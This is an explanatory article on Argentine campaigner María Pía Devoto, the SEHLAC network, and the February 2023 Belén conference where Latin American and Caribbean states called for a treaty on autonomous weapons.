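# María Pía Devoto and the 2023 Belén conference on autonomous weapons in Costa Rica

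## Devoto, her network and the stalled talks on autonomous weapons

On 23 and 24 February 2023, the government of Costa Rica and the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation, held the first intergovernmental meeting of Latin American and Caribbean states on autonomous weapons. More than 30 states adopted a closing statement, the Belén Communiqué, calling for the urgent negotiation of a binding international treaty, as Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch reported the following month in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. María Pía Devoto, an Argentine disarmament campaigner, coordinated the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean (SEHLAC, after its Spanish name), a network of civil-society groups that had pressed the region's governments for such a step since at least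 2020. Others in the network did a good deal of its work, and the wider international campaign did more still.

### What the weapons are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A program determines what the weapon hits and when, using data from sensors such as cameras, radar or heat detectors. Docherty (2023) used much the same definition in her speech to the Costa Rican conference, *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*. She raised particular concern about systems that target people and systems that apply force without meaningful human control.

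Meaningful human control is the demand that a person understand, direct and answer for each use of force, and not merely switch the weapon on. It is central to the work of Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty (in 2020 it still called itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots). Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020), an Argentine news report, mentions two machines that show where the campaigners drew the line. South Korea has developed a fixed sentry robot that can identify, track and fire on intruders, and the campaign counted it as a precursor of autonomous weapons. It did not count the American drone that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, because that drone had a human operator, even if thousands of kilometres away. The test is therefore whether a person chose the target at the time of the attack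 and can answer for the choice, regardless of how far away the target was or how advanced the machine is.

Campaigners have widened their definition of autonomous weapons. Around 2020 they usually spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that lack meaningful human control, and wanted those banned. Docherty's 2023 definition also includes weapons that a person can still control, which the campaign wants regulated. Campaigners and many governments therefore now favour a treaty of prohibitions and regulations, which would ban some autonomous weapons and allow the rest under rules that keep them under human control.

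### A forum that one state can stop

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the treaty's parties agreed in 2013 that their chair should convene an informal meeting of experts. A more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), took over in 2017.

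The GGE cannot decide on its own to start negotiating a treaty. The parties to the CCW meet each year to decide what the group may do and for how long. At their 2025 meeting, they gave it ten days in 2026, as the chair recalled in a session transcribed by the United Nations (2026). Changing the group's mandate from discussion to negotiation requires consensus among the parties, which in practice means that nobody objects. The convention had 128 parties in September 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025), so one party could block negotiations that the other 127 wanted. In that case, either the old mandate stands or the parties settle on wording weak enough for the objector to accept, and the group resumes talks the next year.

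The parties to the CCW adopted guiding principles for their discussions in 2019, but by March 2023 they had agreed on nothing of substance since, according to Docherty and Wareham. Human Rights Watch (2021) found wide backing for a legal instrument at the 2020 meeting, and growing agreement that it should combine prohibitions with regulations. Algeria's delegation did not regard the guiding principles as an end in themselves and wanted them to have a legal foundation. But India, Russia and the United States had long resisted a new treaty, and from 2021 a handful of military powers, notably Russia, repeatedly blocked proposals to begin negotiating one. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, wrote that supporters of a ban already thought the CCW had run its course. The GGE was still discussing a draft text in September 2026, according to Human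 Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

Docherty and Wareham are not neutral. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, and the campaign had long been moving towards their conclusion that states should leave the CCW for a forum that can vote. There is a decent case for consensus. Russia and the United States might join a treaty they had the power to veto, whereas one that like-minded states write elsewhere may bind mainly governments with no such weapons to give up. The campaigners reply that states negotiated the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions outside the UN, and the ban on nuclear weapons through the General Assembly. The *Just Security* article puts the time such negotiations need at 15 months or less. These precedents are good evidence that states can negotiate quickly once they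 leave a blocked forum, but weaker evidence that the big military powers will follow, since Russia and the United States have stayed out of all three treaties.

About a third of the world's states, including several in the Caribbean, are outside the CCW. Their governments can watch the talks but have no part in the consensus, so their support or objection doesn't affect the outcome. In the General Assembly, each has one vote, the same as Russia. Docherty and Wareham gave this as a reason to move to a forum more open to countries outside the convention. They noted that Trinidad and Tobago was among the states at the Costa Rican conference that welcomed action in other venues, such as the General Assembly.

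### Devoto's route from guns to autonomous weapons

Devoto worked on small arms before she turned to autonomous weapons. She studied political science, international relations and economics, and directed the Asociación para Políticas Públicas (APP), a Buenos Aires association founded in 2002, just after Argentina's economic and political collapse. *Strength in Diversity* (Masters 2022), a briefing paper for the International Action Network on Small Arms, drew on a 2021 interview with her about those years. APP and other groups formed an Argentine disarmament network in 2004, when the country had 1.2 million legally owned guns and about as many illegal ones. They took proposals for gun laws to parliament and to ministers, who, as Devoto remembered it, were polite but did not really see the problem.

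In July 2006, a gunman killed a university student, Alfredo Marcenac, in a busy street and wounded six other people. The gunman owned his weapon legally. Marcenac's parents joined the campaign, and in August a bill to pay people who voluntarily surrendered firearms reached Congress. The network had worked with the government on the draft. It then helped the responsible agency run the programme and urged mothers to persuade their sons to hand in weapons. Argentina collected and destroyed more than 300,000 guns between 2007 and 2015. Credit for this belongs jointly to the state agency and the coalition, which included Devoto.

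Devoto also worked on cluster munitions, a closer parallel to the later effort on autonomous weapons. Argentina took part in the negotiations for the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which states held outside the CCW, and adopted the text. Two years later it had still not signed, citing possible loopholes. Devoto told the Cluster Munition Coalition, which had campaigned for the ban, that Argentina "can't have it both ways" (*Countdown to entry into force*, 2010). She had thus seen early on that a Latin American government could speak up for a ban and then not sign the treaty.

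Devoto took up autonomous weapons later and, by her own account, slowly. In *Maria Pia*, a profile for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, she wrote that she had known of killer robots from the beginning but had not understood the issue or its implications until she became more involved. Even in 2021 she told an interviewer that "my cause is guns".

### SEHLAC and its seat in the campaign

SEHLAC dates from 2008. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018), its purpose was to coordinate non-governmental organisations' work on armed violence and humanitarian problems in the region. Autonomous weapons were one of several issues it worked on. UIA's directory entry *Seguridad Humana en América Latina y el Caribe (SEHLAC)* also lists it as a member of an international network on explosive weapons and a partner of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. APP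 was its Argentine member. In 2020 SEHLAC had contributors in Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico and Peru, some with backgrounds much like Devoto's. Wanda Muñoz, a Mexican consultant, told the Nobel Women's Initiative in *It is unacceptable for a machine to decide, basically on its own* that she had worked on the landmine and cluster munition treaties before joining.

SEHLAC had a seat on the steering committee, the main decision-making body of the Stop Killer Robots coalition. It was the only regional network among the committee's eleven members in October 2018, and it was still a member in February 2020. The Campaña Colombiana Contra Minas, the Colombian campaign against landmines, represented SEHLAC on the committee in 2018, rather than Devoto, and the coalition's later page, *Steering Committee*, gives the same name. Devoto was SEHLAC's coordinator in February 2020 and in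 April 2024, when TEDIC's *We urge Paraguay and UN member states to regulate autonomous weapons* gave her that title. A more recent list from UNLIREC, the UN's disarmament centre for the region, names María Eugenia Villarreal as regional coordinator.

### Buenos Aires, February 2020

Devoto's best-documented work on autonomous weapons before 2023 was on the second global meeting of Stop Killer Robots, held in Buenos Aires from 26 to 28 February 2020. APP hosted it, and Devoto led the local team. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* reports that more than 80 campaigners came from 35 countries. Thirteen of those countries were in the Americas, including Costa Rica. None was a Caribbean island state, so the part of the region with the least say in Geneva was missing from Buenos Aires as well.

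Devoto used the occasion to call on "our countries" to lead the international negotiations for a ban, telling the news agency Télam that it was completely unacceptable to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. She wanted the weapons banned before they were deployed, and cited blinding lasers, which states prohibited in 1995 on the ground that they would cause excessive harm. A killing in 2006 had moved politicians to act on guns, but she was now asking them to act without a victim to cite.

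Her position was narrower than the slogan suggests. She said the campaign did not object to some autonomy in weapons, provided that people kept meaningful control over the critical functions. This is close to the later formula of prohibitions and regulations. She also addressed the military argument for such weapons, that robot soldiers feel no hunger, tiredness or pain. She replied that they also lack compassion and cannot interpret a complex situation as it changes.

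A small delegation met Argentina's defence minister, its vice-minister of foreign affairs and two senators during the week, and the Senate issued a proclamation welcoming the meeting. The Argentine government was a natural target for lobbying because it was new. By Notife's count, Argentina was already one of 30 countries that had spoken in favour of a ban in the CCW, so the campaigners were asking a state that agreed with them to lead. Diplomats from Argentina and Paraguay also joined a session on the limits of the CCW talks and how to negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

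The network still worked through the Geneva talks, however. In a template letter under its name, dated Buenos Aires, June 2020, it asked states to send the GGE written comments on how much human control they thought necessary and whether they wanted a binding ban or some other regulation (SEHLAC, 2020). It named the CCW's review conference in December 2021 as the time for measurable progress. The letter survives as an unsigned copy on a study-materials site, addressed to El Salvador, so it is better evidence of what the network wanted to ask than of what any government received.

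### Why Latin America

Latin American countries were not building autonomous weapons, so a minister might well have wondered why the issue concerned them. SEHLAC's fullest answer was *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* ("The risks of autonomous weapons"), a 2020 paper by Muñoz and Mariana Díaz, a Mexican specialist in gender and disability. Devoto did not co-write it. Muñoz and Díaz accepted that artificial intelligence in the region went mostly into industry, finance, health and education, but they worried about weapons arriving from outside.

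They argued that governments might buy or copy autonomous weapons and use them for policing and surveillance, where human rights violations would be likely. They also argued that armed groups might get the weapons the same way they get guns, and cited Mexico's foreign minister, who had said in 2019 that 2.2 per cent of the arms sold in the United States end up in Mexico. Border forces might use the weapons against migrants. People had already called for landmines on the border between Mexico and the United States, and drones with facial recognition had reportedly patrolled it. The smuggling argument seems the strongest, because it assumes only that new weapons will travel the way old ones do. How easily a criminal group could operate or copy an autonomous weapon is less certain than they made it sound.

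They also expected the weapons to make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had found that commercial face-analysis software had error rates of about 1 per cent for light-skinned men and 35 per cent for dark-skinned women. That software guessed a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from what a weapon's sensors would do, so the error rates give reason to suspect bias in the weapons but don't measure it. Muñoz and Díaz granted that autonomous weapons might spare soldiers' lives, but thought civilians would suffer as a result. As an example of who dies in the region's wars, they cited the Colombian conflict, which killed 215,005 civilians and 46,813 combatants between 1958 and 2018.

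Muñoz and Díaz also pointed to the region's record. Latin America had declared itself free of nuclear weapons in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which now has 33 member countries, and in 2010 Central America became the first region free of antipersonnel mines. They wanted governments to take similar action on autonomous weapons.

Devoto's own stated reasons are shorter and much less regional. In her campaign profile, she wrote that growing autonomy in weapons completely changes warfare, into "a total dehumanization". She thought every country should adopt ethical principles and a national plan for technology. Asked why she belonged to the movement, she said it felt like being in a big family looking for a better world.

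By 2022 she was raising the subject with governments outside Argentina. That September she visited Paraguay, where she joined a panel after a screening of the campaign documentary *Immoral Code*. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights organisation and coalition member, used her visit to discuss the country's position with legislators and officials from the interior and foreign ministries. In November, three months before the conference in Costa Rica, the countries of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, met in Montevideo to discuss autonomous weapons, and TEDIC presented its concerns there.

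## The February 2023 conference and civil society's part in it

Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM had worked together on autonomous weapons since 2021. That year the ministries of foreign affairs, public security and science joined the foundation in launching a national campaign, "For a country free of autonomous weapons", according to the organisers' announcement in Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*. FUNPADEM, the government's partner in running the conference, was also a member of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wanted the conference to lead to a treaty. The coalition supported the event too, according to its *Annual Report 2022* (2024).

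SEHLAC had hoped for measurable progress at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in December 2021, but the parties could not agree on a mandate to work towards any form of regulation, according to the news agency Pressenza. In October 2022 the campaign helped 70 states deliver a joint statement at the General Assembly, where they did not need other states' consent. They asked for internationally agreed rules and limits, but not for a treaty. Costa Rica hoped to get further with a smaller group of countries.

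### The campaign's own meeting, 20 to 22 February

Stop Killer Robots held its fourth global meeting in San José in the three days before the governments met. It was the first since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and 68 campaigners came from 29 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*. The coalition had grown to more than 200 organisations by then, but the meeting was smaller than the one in Buenos Aires three years earlier. The coalition paid for ten young campaigners from eight countries to attend with money from a peace prize it had won in 2020.

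The theme was "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's term for turning people into data and then harming them through decisions or actions based on that data. Examples would range from the mild case of software that rejects a loan application because of a score to the extreme case of a weapon that fires because a sensor reading matches a stored profile. As Pressenza summarised it, the campaign objected to automated decisions that hurt people and that remove or replace human involvement and responsibility. It did not object to all use of personal data.

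The term "digital dehumanisation" was partly a way to reach the public. Stop Killer Robots had launched it as a social media theme in November 2022, hoping that people who had never thought about disarmament would recognise the problem from ordinary life. It also accompanied a change in the campaign's aims. Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student and former Human Rights Watch employee who attended, wrote that the campaign had at first sought to ban only systems that by their nature lack meaningful human control. It had since added a ban on systems that target people. Digital dehumanisation is the reason for that second ban, because such a weapon treats its victim as data even when it hits the person its users meant to hit.

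The problem is older than artificial intelligence. An antipersonnel mine already responds to a person only as weight on a pressure plate. This similarity makes the concept less novel than its name suggests, but it also gives campaigners a useful precedent, because most states have banned those mines.

One session dealt with human rights, which Kantack thought the Geneva talks had neglected. The CCW is a treaty about the conduct of war, so its delegates mostly discuss the law of armed conflict. Policing and border control fall under human rights law instead, and Muñoz and Díaz had expected Latin American governments to use autonomous weapons there. In another session, Docherty presented a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic on where states could negotiate a treaty if they left the CCW. Campaigners of several religions also formed an inter-faith group. That May, the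 group issued a joint call for a treaty, which the World Council of Churches published as *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023).

Stop Killer Robots was still taking part in the Geneva talks, however. On 20 February, the day its own meeting opened, the campaign spoke at an online consultation held by the GGE under its Brazilian chair, Flávio Damico. It told delegates that their proposals did too little to rule out targeting people, and that non-binding principles and practices would not be enough. Mexico and Uruguay supported the chair's plans for the year. Russia asked everyone to build bridges. In *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1*, Laura Varella (2023) found this odd from a country that had repeatedly used the consensus rule to prevent compromise. Varella was writing for the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom,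 a leading member of the campaign.

Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice-minister of multilateral affairs and one of the conference's hosts, came to the campaigners' closing session just before the governments met. Representatives of several other states also attended. He told the campaigners, "We cannot wait any longer," and discussed the political difficulties ahead with members.

### Who came to Belén, and why they met there

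The governments' conference took place on 23 and 24 February in Belén, in the province of Heredia, just outside San José. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, a statement by New Zealand campaigners, lists 29 Latin American and Caribbean states that took part, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Cuba and Venezuela. Ten of the 29 were island states. Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis are not on the list. Other accounts put the number of participants at 33 or at more than 30 but do not name them, and these figures may come from the endorsements of the closing statement.

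The conference gave Caribbean states outside the CCW a chance to help write a joint position. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) lists their inclusion in the discussion as one of the main achievements. Article 36, a British organisation that supports the campaign's staff, had an interest in a good result, but including these states was a real gain.

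Thirteen states from outside the region came as observers. Just Security lists Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. On 16 February, a week before the conference, the United States had proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence, and the Netherlands had issued a call to action at a summit in The Hague. Unlike a treaty, neither would be legally binding.

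Costa Rica gave cautious reasons for calling the meeting. In their announcement, the organisers described the country as a neutral, unarmed democracy in a region free of nuclear weapons. They cited reports of increasingly autonomous weapons and the UN Secretary-General's view that such weapons are "morally repugnant". They hoped to revive the international debate and advance negotiations in both the CCW and other forums, and did not propose abandoning the Geneva talks.

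Campaigners saw the conference as a bolder move. Ben Donaldson of the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK) was in Costa Rica that week, and UNA-UK wrote in *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* that meeting outside the CCW, which works by consensus, had made a strong call possible. It compared the conference to those that governments had held on their own before the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that still takes part in the Geneva talks has little reason to announce that it has lost faith in them.

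Because of the change of venue, Russia and the United States could listen and argue but could not veto the closing statement, which the region's governments controlled.

Much of the persuading probably happened before the conference. Stop Killer Robots reported a series of diplomatic consultations in New York and Geneva ahead of the Communiqué. On the conference's second day, the news agency Andina published *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023), in which Peru's foreign ministry said its two delegates were there to promote the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. That wording is close to the statement the governments adopted. The Philippine delegate also expected "a resounding declaration" from the Latin American states. In any case, two days would have been very little time for some 30 governments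 to write a common position from scratch.

### The case for binding rules

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, addressed the conference by video. According to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023), she said nine years of attempts to create a regulatory framework had failed. Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made a fuller case for a treaty. The ICRC has a recognised role in promoting the laws of war, so governments tend to treat its legal proposals differently from a campaign's.

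In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) first asked how civilians and injured soldiers, whom the laws of war protect, would remain safe if those who use a weapon no longer controlled whom it killed or what it destroyed. She feared that this loss of control would also make it harder for fighters to obey the law. She then asked, as a question of values, whether people should accept "machine calculations" in place of conscious decisions about human life. She wanted a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed or used to target humans directly, with strict limits on developing and using the rest.

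She called this an urgent priority for the present. Public evidence that autonomous weapons had been used was still limited. The Tico Times reported that the UN had documented only one case, of Turkish drones in Libya in 2020. It described the drones as having considerable capacity for autonomy, which does not establish that they chose their own targets. Docherty and Wareham added that armies were already using weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine. The case for acting in 2023 therefore rested more on how the technology was expected to develop than on documented harm.

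Spoljaric Egger also praised her audience, with some justification. She said many of the region's states had helped bring about the nuclear ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, and had helped stop weaker standards in the CCW from undermining the ban on cluster munitions. The praise fitted some countries better than others. Argentina helped negotiate the cluster munition ban but then did not sign it, as Devoto had complained in 2010.

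Docherty, speaking on an expert panel, asked for two prohibitions much like the ICRC's. The first would cover weapons that target people. These weapons apply force when their sensors detect a match with a "target profile", a set of criteria such as weight or heat signature. Docherty argued that this denies people their dignity because a machine cannot understand what a life is worth. Like Muñoz and Díaz, she expected biased results. She added that a user could also discriminate on purpose by choosing criteria such as skin colour, or a beard to identify young men of military age.

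The second prohibition would cover weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. An attacker in war has to tell civilians from combatants, and fighters from those who are wounded or surrendering. Docherty doubted that a machine could pick up the tone of voice or facial expression that often reveals the difference. An attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, drawing on experience, ethics and common sense. The test is stricter in policing, where officers may use force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. An officer can sometimes calm a frightened person, but Docherty thought a machine could not, and that people would be less willing to surrender to one.

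Some of these objections depend on what machines can do. Docherty said that nobody can program a machine in advance for an infinite number of changing situations, which is a stronger objection to software that follows fixed rules than to software that learns. But learning makes the other problem worse, because it is harder for people to foresee what a trained system will do. Better technology would not weaken the argument from dignity, but that argument will persuade only people who already think it matters who or what decides to kill.

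Docherty's last legal point was that it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. When such a weapon does something that would be a crime for a soldier, a court may be unable to convict the operator, who could neither predict nor control the act, and victims would face many obstacles in suing the manufacturer. One reply is that a commander who launches a weapon knowing it is unpredictable is at fault for the launch. That argument would not cover a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon.

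For weapons that would remain legal, Docherty broke meaningful human control into parts that a treaty could specify. Operators would have to understand how the system works, the system would have to be predictable and reliable, and users would have to restrict how long and over what area it operates. Her proposal differed slightly from Spoljaric Egger's, whose ban was based on unpredictability, because she treated predictability as only one part of control. A predictable weapon that searched a wide area for weeks could fall under the ICRC's strict limits rather than its ban, yet still fail to meet Docherty's requirements.

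Docherty wanted these rules in a treaty because a political declaration is not legally binding. She argued that even if the military powers did not join, the stigma a treaty attaches to a weapon can influence states and armed groups outside it. At least one observer government, the Philippines, also preferred binding rules to voluntary ones. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact* reports that the country's delegate accepted voluntary rules only so far as they led towards binding ones. The Philippines had already proposed a binding protocol with Latin American partners.

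### Civil society in the room, and what SEHLAC did

Costa Rica made sure that non-governmental organisations could make statements and sit on panels. They spoke on 24 February, the day the governments adopted the Communiqué. Hayato Yamashita of Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the campaign, called for a treaty and asked states to reject the idea that people may leave decisions of life and death to machines (Soka Gakkai International, *SGI Participates in Seminal Conferences on Autonomous Weapons Systems in Costa Rica*, 2023). The Communiqué's text was probably well advanced by then, so statements like this one are unlikely to have changed it much. Civil society had better chances to shape the result through FUNPADEM's place among the organisers and the campaign's contacts with diplomats in the preceding months.

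SEHLAC's documented part was mostly inside the coalition that backed the conference. It shared responsibility for the coalition's work through the seat it still held on the steering committee, by then a body of nine organisations that oversaw membership, grants, finances and staff. In the year to March 2023, the coalition gave its members $309,200 in small grants worldwide. Some of that paid for regional work in Latin America and for national work in countries including Argentina, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru, but the total does not show how much SEHLAC received.

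The network had also kept up its work in Geneva. The United Nations (2022) listed Devoto's association, APP, under SEHLAC's name in the campaign's delegation to that year's GGE talks. The list gives organisations rather than people. The clearest evidence that campaigners lobbied foreign ministries before the conference is still Devoto's visit to Paraguay in September 2022 and TEDIC's presentation to the Mercosur countries that November. Stop Killer Robots did not say who took part in the consultations in New York and Geneva.

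Devoto's part in the week is undocumented. Kantack, Human Rights Watch and Soka Gakkai International do not mention her in their accounts, and Stop Killer Robots names neither her nor any other SEHLAC speaker. In Buenos Aires in 2020, she had sat beside Jody Williams at the opening press conference. She later became chair of Stop Killer Robots' steering committee and signed the foreword to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) in that role.

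## What the Belén Communiqué says and who endorsed it

In the preamble to the Belén Communiqué, the governments explained why autonomous weapons worried them. They then listed four things they would do, which The Costa Rica News reports in *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*. They would work together to promote the urgent negotiation of a treaty, and would actively help form common positions to advance those negotiations. They would strengthen their cooperation with international organisations, academics and civil society, a commitment that networks such as SEHLAC could cite when lobbying a reluctant ministry. They would also continue their discussions and possibly develop recommendations for the CCW and other forums.

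Accounts differ on how firm a promise this was. *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes the states as "committing" to promote negotiations. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), a statement to the GGE that March, describes them as acknowledging the need for negotiations. The ICRC's description is probably closer to the text. A month after the Belén conference, leaders of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries repeated the four points in nearly the same terms in the Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), and they too introduced them by recognising a need for new action.

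### Dangers, human control and the law

The governments described the dangers in general terms. According to extracts in Just Security, they said that emerging technologies posed "concrete challenges to international peace and security" and that the role of people in war had become less clear. They added that a full assessment would require a holistic understanding of how autonomy affects human control. A sceptical diplomat could cite this last point as a reason for more study before any negotiation.

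The Belén Communiqué is more definite about meaningful human control, which it calls "paramount" for preventing the further dehumanisation of war and ensuring "individual accountability and state responsibility". Individual accountability means that a court can try the person who ordered or carried out an unlawful attack. State responsibility means that a country answers for the wrongful acts of its forces, for example by paying compensation.

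The governments did not define meaningful human control, though the definition matters. The State of Palestine gave an example in its submission to the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which collects the views of governments and other bodies. A weapon might find a target by itself but fire only after someone presses a key. If that person presses it without considering who is about to die, the result is the same as if nobody had been there. Palestine called this a "nominal human input" and wanted any treaty to treat such a weapon as autonomous, so that a manufacturer could not escape the rules by adding a button.

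The preamble also cites the UN Charter, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, which also covers policing. But the pledge to seek a treaty, as Scoop quotes it, mentions only international law in general, humanitarian law and "ethical perspectives". The Ibero-American leaders added human rights law to their version of the pledge.

The governments also invoked the Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, people in war keep some protection even where no treaty covers their case. That protection comes from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". States have repeated the clause in later treaties, including in the preamble of the CCW. The clause appeals to opponents of autonomous weapons because no treaty deals with these weapons specifically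 and many people find them abhorrent.

It is less clear what the clause can achieve alone. Several states told the United Nations in 2024 that using autonomous weapons without human control would probably violate it. Russia replied that humanity and public conscience could not be the sole and sufficient ground for restricting a weapon. Since governments disagree about what the public conscience requires, the clause is more useful as a reason to write a rule than as a replacement for one. The Communiqué seems to use it that way, because it calls on the international community to respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework".

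### What "prohibitions and regulations" leaves open

The Communiqué's main demand is that governments urgently start work on a binding treaty containing "prohibitions and regulations with regard to autonomy in weapons systems". Such a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A code of conduct would not meet the demand because it is not binding.

Within those limits, almost everything remains open, including which weapons to ban. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban all autonomous weapons that target people. In the 2024 submissions, according to the United Nations, many states wanted to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control or cannot comply with humanitarian law, but only "several" wanted to ban those designed to target humans directly. For example, some governments would ban a robot that fires at any soldier who enters a stretch of front line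 with no civilians in it, because it targets people, while others might allow it with limits on where and for how long it operates. Both groups could endorse the Communiqué without contradicting themselves.

The regulations are just as open. Proposals to the UN included limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, as well as requirements for testing, operator training and a way to switch the weapon off. Several states would exempt some automatic defences against aircraft and missiles. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, in addition to specific bans. A treaty on the Belén model could include such an obligation but would not have to.

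In July 2022, thirteen countries had proposed more detailed wording in a draft protocol on autonomous weapons. It was meant to be the sixth protocol to the CCW, a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Eight of the thirteen countries were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. The Communiqué notes that a group of states had presented this draft, but does not adopt it as the region's position. That probably made it easier for other governments to agree, but it left the hardest questions for later.

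### Legal force, forum and timetable

The governments wanted a global treaty. The Communiqué does not create a regional zone free of autonomous weapons, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco did for nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. It is a political statement that did not need parliamentary ratification and cannot be enforced in court, so a government that endorsed it can still buy or build such weapons without breaking any law. It has no more legal force than the voluntary codes that campaigners criticise, but unlike them it calls for binding law.

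The communiqué does not name a place for the negotiations. The governments mentioned the CCW first and then "other multilateral fora", and only in connection with possible recommendations. Campaigners read more into those three words than they support. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomes a "decision to work in alternative forums", and the Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) describes the conference as "gradually sidelining" Geneva. The institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had sent its president, Max Tegmark, to Costa Rica.

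The Communiqué left states free to work inside or outside the CCW, and governments did both. In September 2023 Costa Rica cited it when telling the General Assembly that it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico. Two months later Costa Rica told the CCW that a protocol there was one way to get a treaty. Argentina wrote in 2024 that the CCW was the appropriate forum, though discussions elsewhere might help. Argentina might well have refused to endorse a text that required states to negotiate outside the CCW.

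The Communiqué's only indication of a timetable is the word "urgent". Article 36, which praised the Communiqué, conceded that it "doesn't set a specific roadmap". The governments set no date for starting talks or for meeting again, so it is hard to say when any of them would have broken its commitment.

### How many states endorsed it

Many accounts attribute the Communiqué to 33 states, which would be every state in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Tico Times, The Costa Rica News and Article 36 each gave that number. Spoljaric Egger also used it in a speech in Luxembourg, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the speech in *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*.

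Human Rights Watch was more cautious, although it had staff at the conference. It reported that "more than 30 governments" had endorsed the text (Human Rights Watch, 2023), and Wareham (2023) told the GGE that "nearly every country" in the region had done so. The ICRC and Amnesty International also put the number at more than 30.

Scoop also attributes the call to 33 states, although its list of participants omits four of the region's states. The Harvard clinic's account says the participating states adopted the Communiqué. Probably either the list is incomplete or some governments endorsed the text without sending anyone, since every other count would be wrong if only the 29 listed states had adopted it.

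Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, report that in November 2023 Costa Rica spoke for the CCW members among "36 signatories" of the Belén text, the Ibero-American text or both. Three of the Ibero-American countries, Andorra, Portugal and Spain, are European. The other 33 signatories make up the whole region, including the four states missing from Scoop's list. Three of those four, Dominica, Grenada, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, are not Ibero-American countries, so they must have endorsed the Belén Communiqué. The fourth, Nicaragua, is an Ibero-American country and may have endorsed only the Ibero-American text.

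If Costa Rica counted correctly, 32 or 33 states endorsed the Communiqué, depending on whether Nicaragua did. The most likely number is 33, but none of these accounts lists the endorsers by name, so "more than 30" is safer. The endorsers included governments as politically different as those of Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil and Chile. That breadth is impressive, though it was easier to achieve because the text left so much open.

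### The American and Dutch alternatives

The two voluntary statements of 16 February both came from a summit in The Hague that the Netherlands hosted with South Korea. Bonnie Jenkins, an American under-secretary of state, presented the proposed American declaration there. Both statements covered military artificial intelligence in general, which is a much broader subject than weapons that choose their own targets.

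According to Klare's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the American declaration calls on states to follow good practice in designing, testing and using these systems, to comply with humanitarian law and to "minimize unintended bias". It draws on the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. A Spanish text from Panama's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Declaración política sobre uso responsable de inteligencia artificial y autonomía* (2024), states explicitly that military uses must comply with international law, meaning the law as it stands. Varella, who had followed the Geneva talks for a campaign member, objected that the declaration "does not recognise that some AWS [autonomous weapon systems] should be prohibited".

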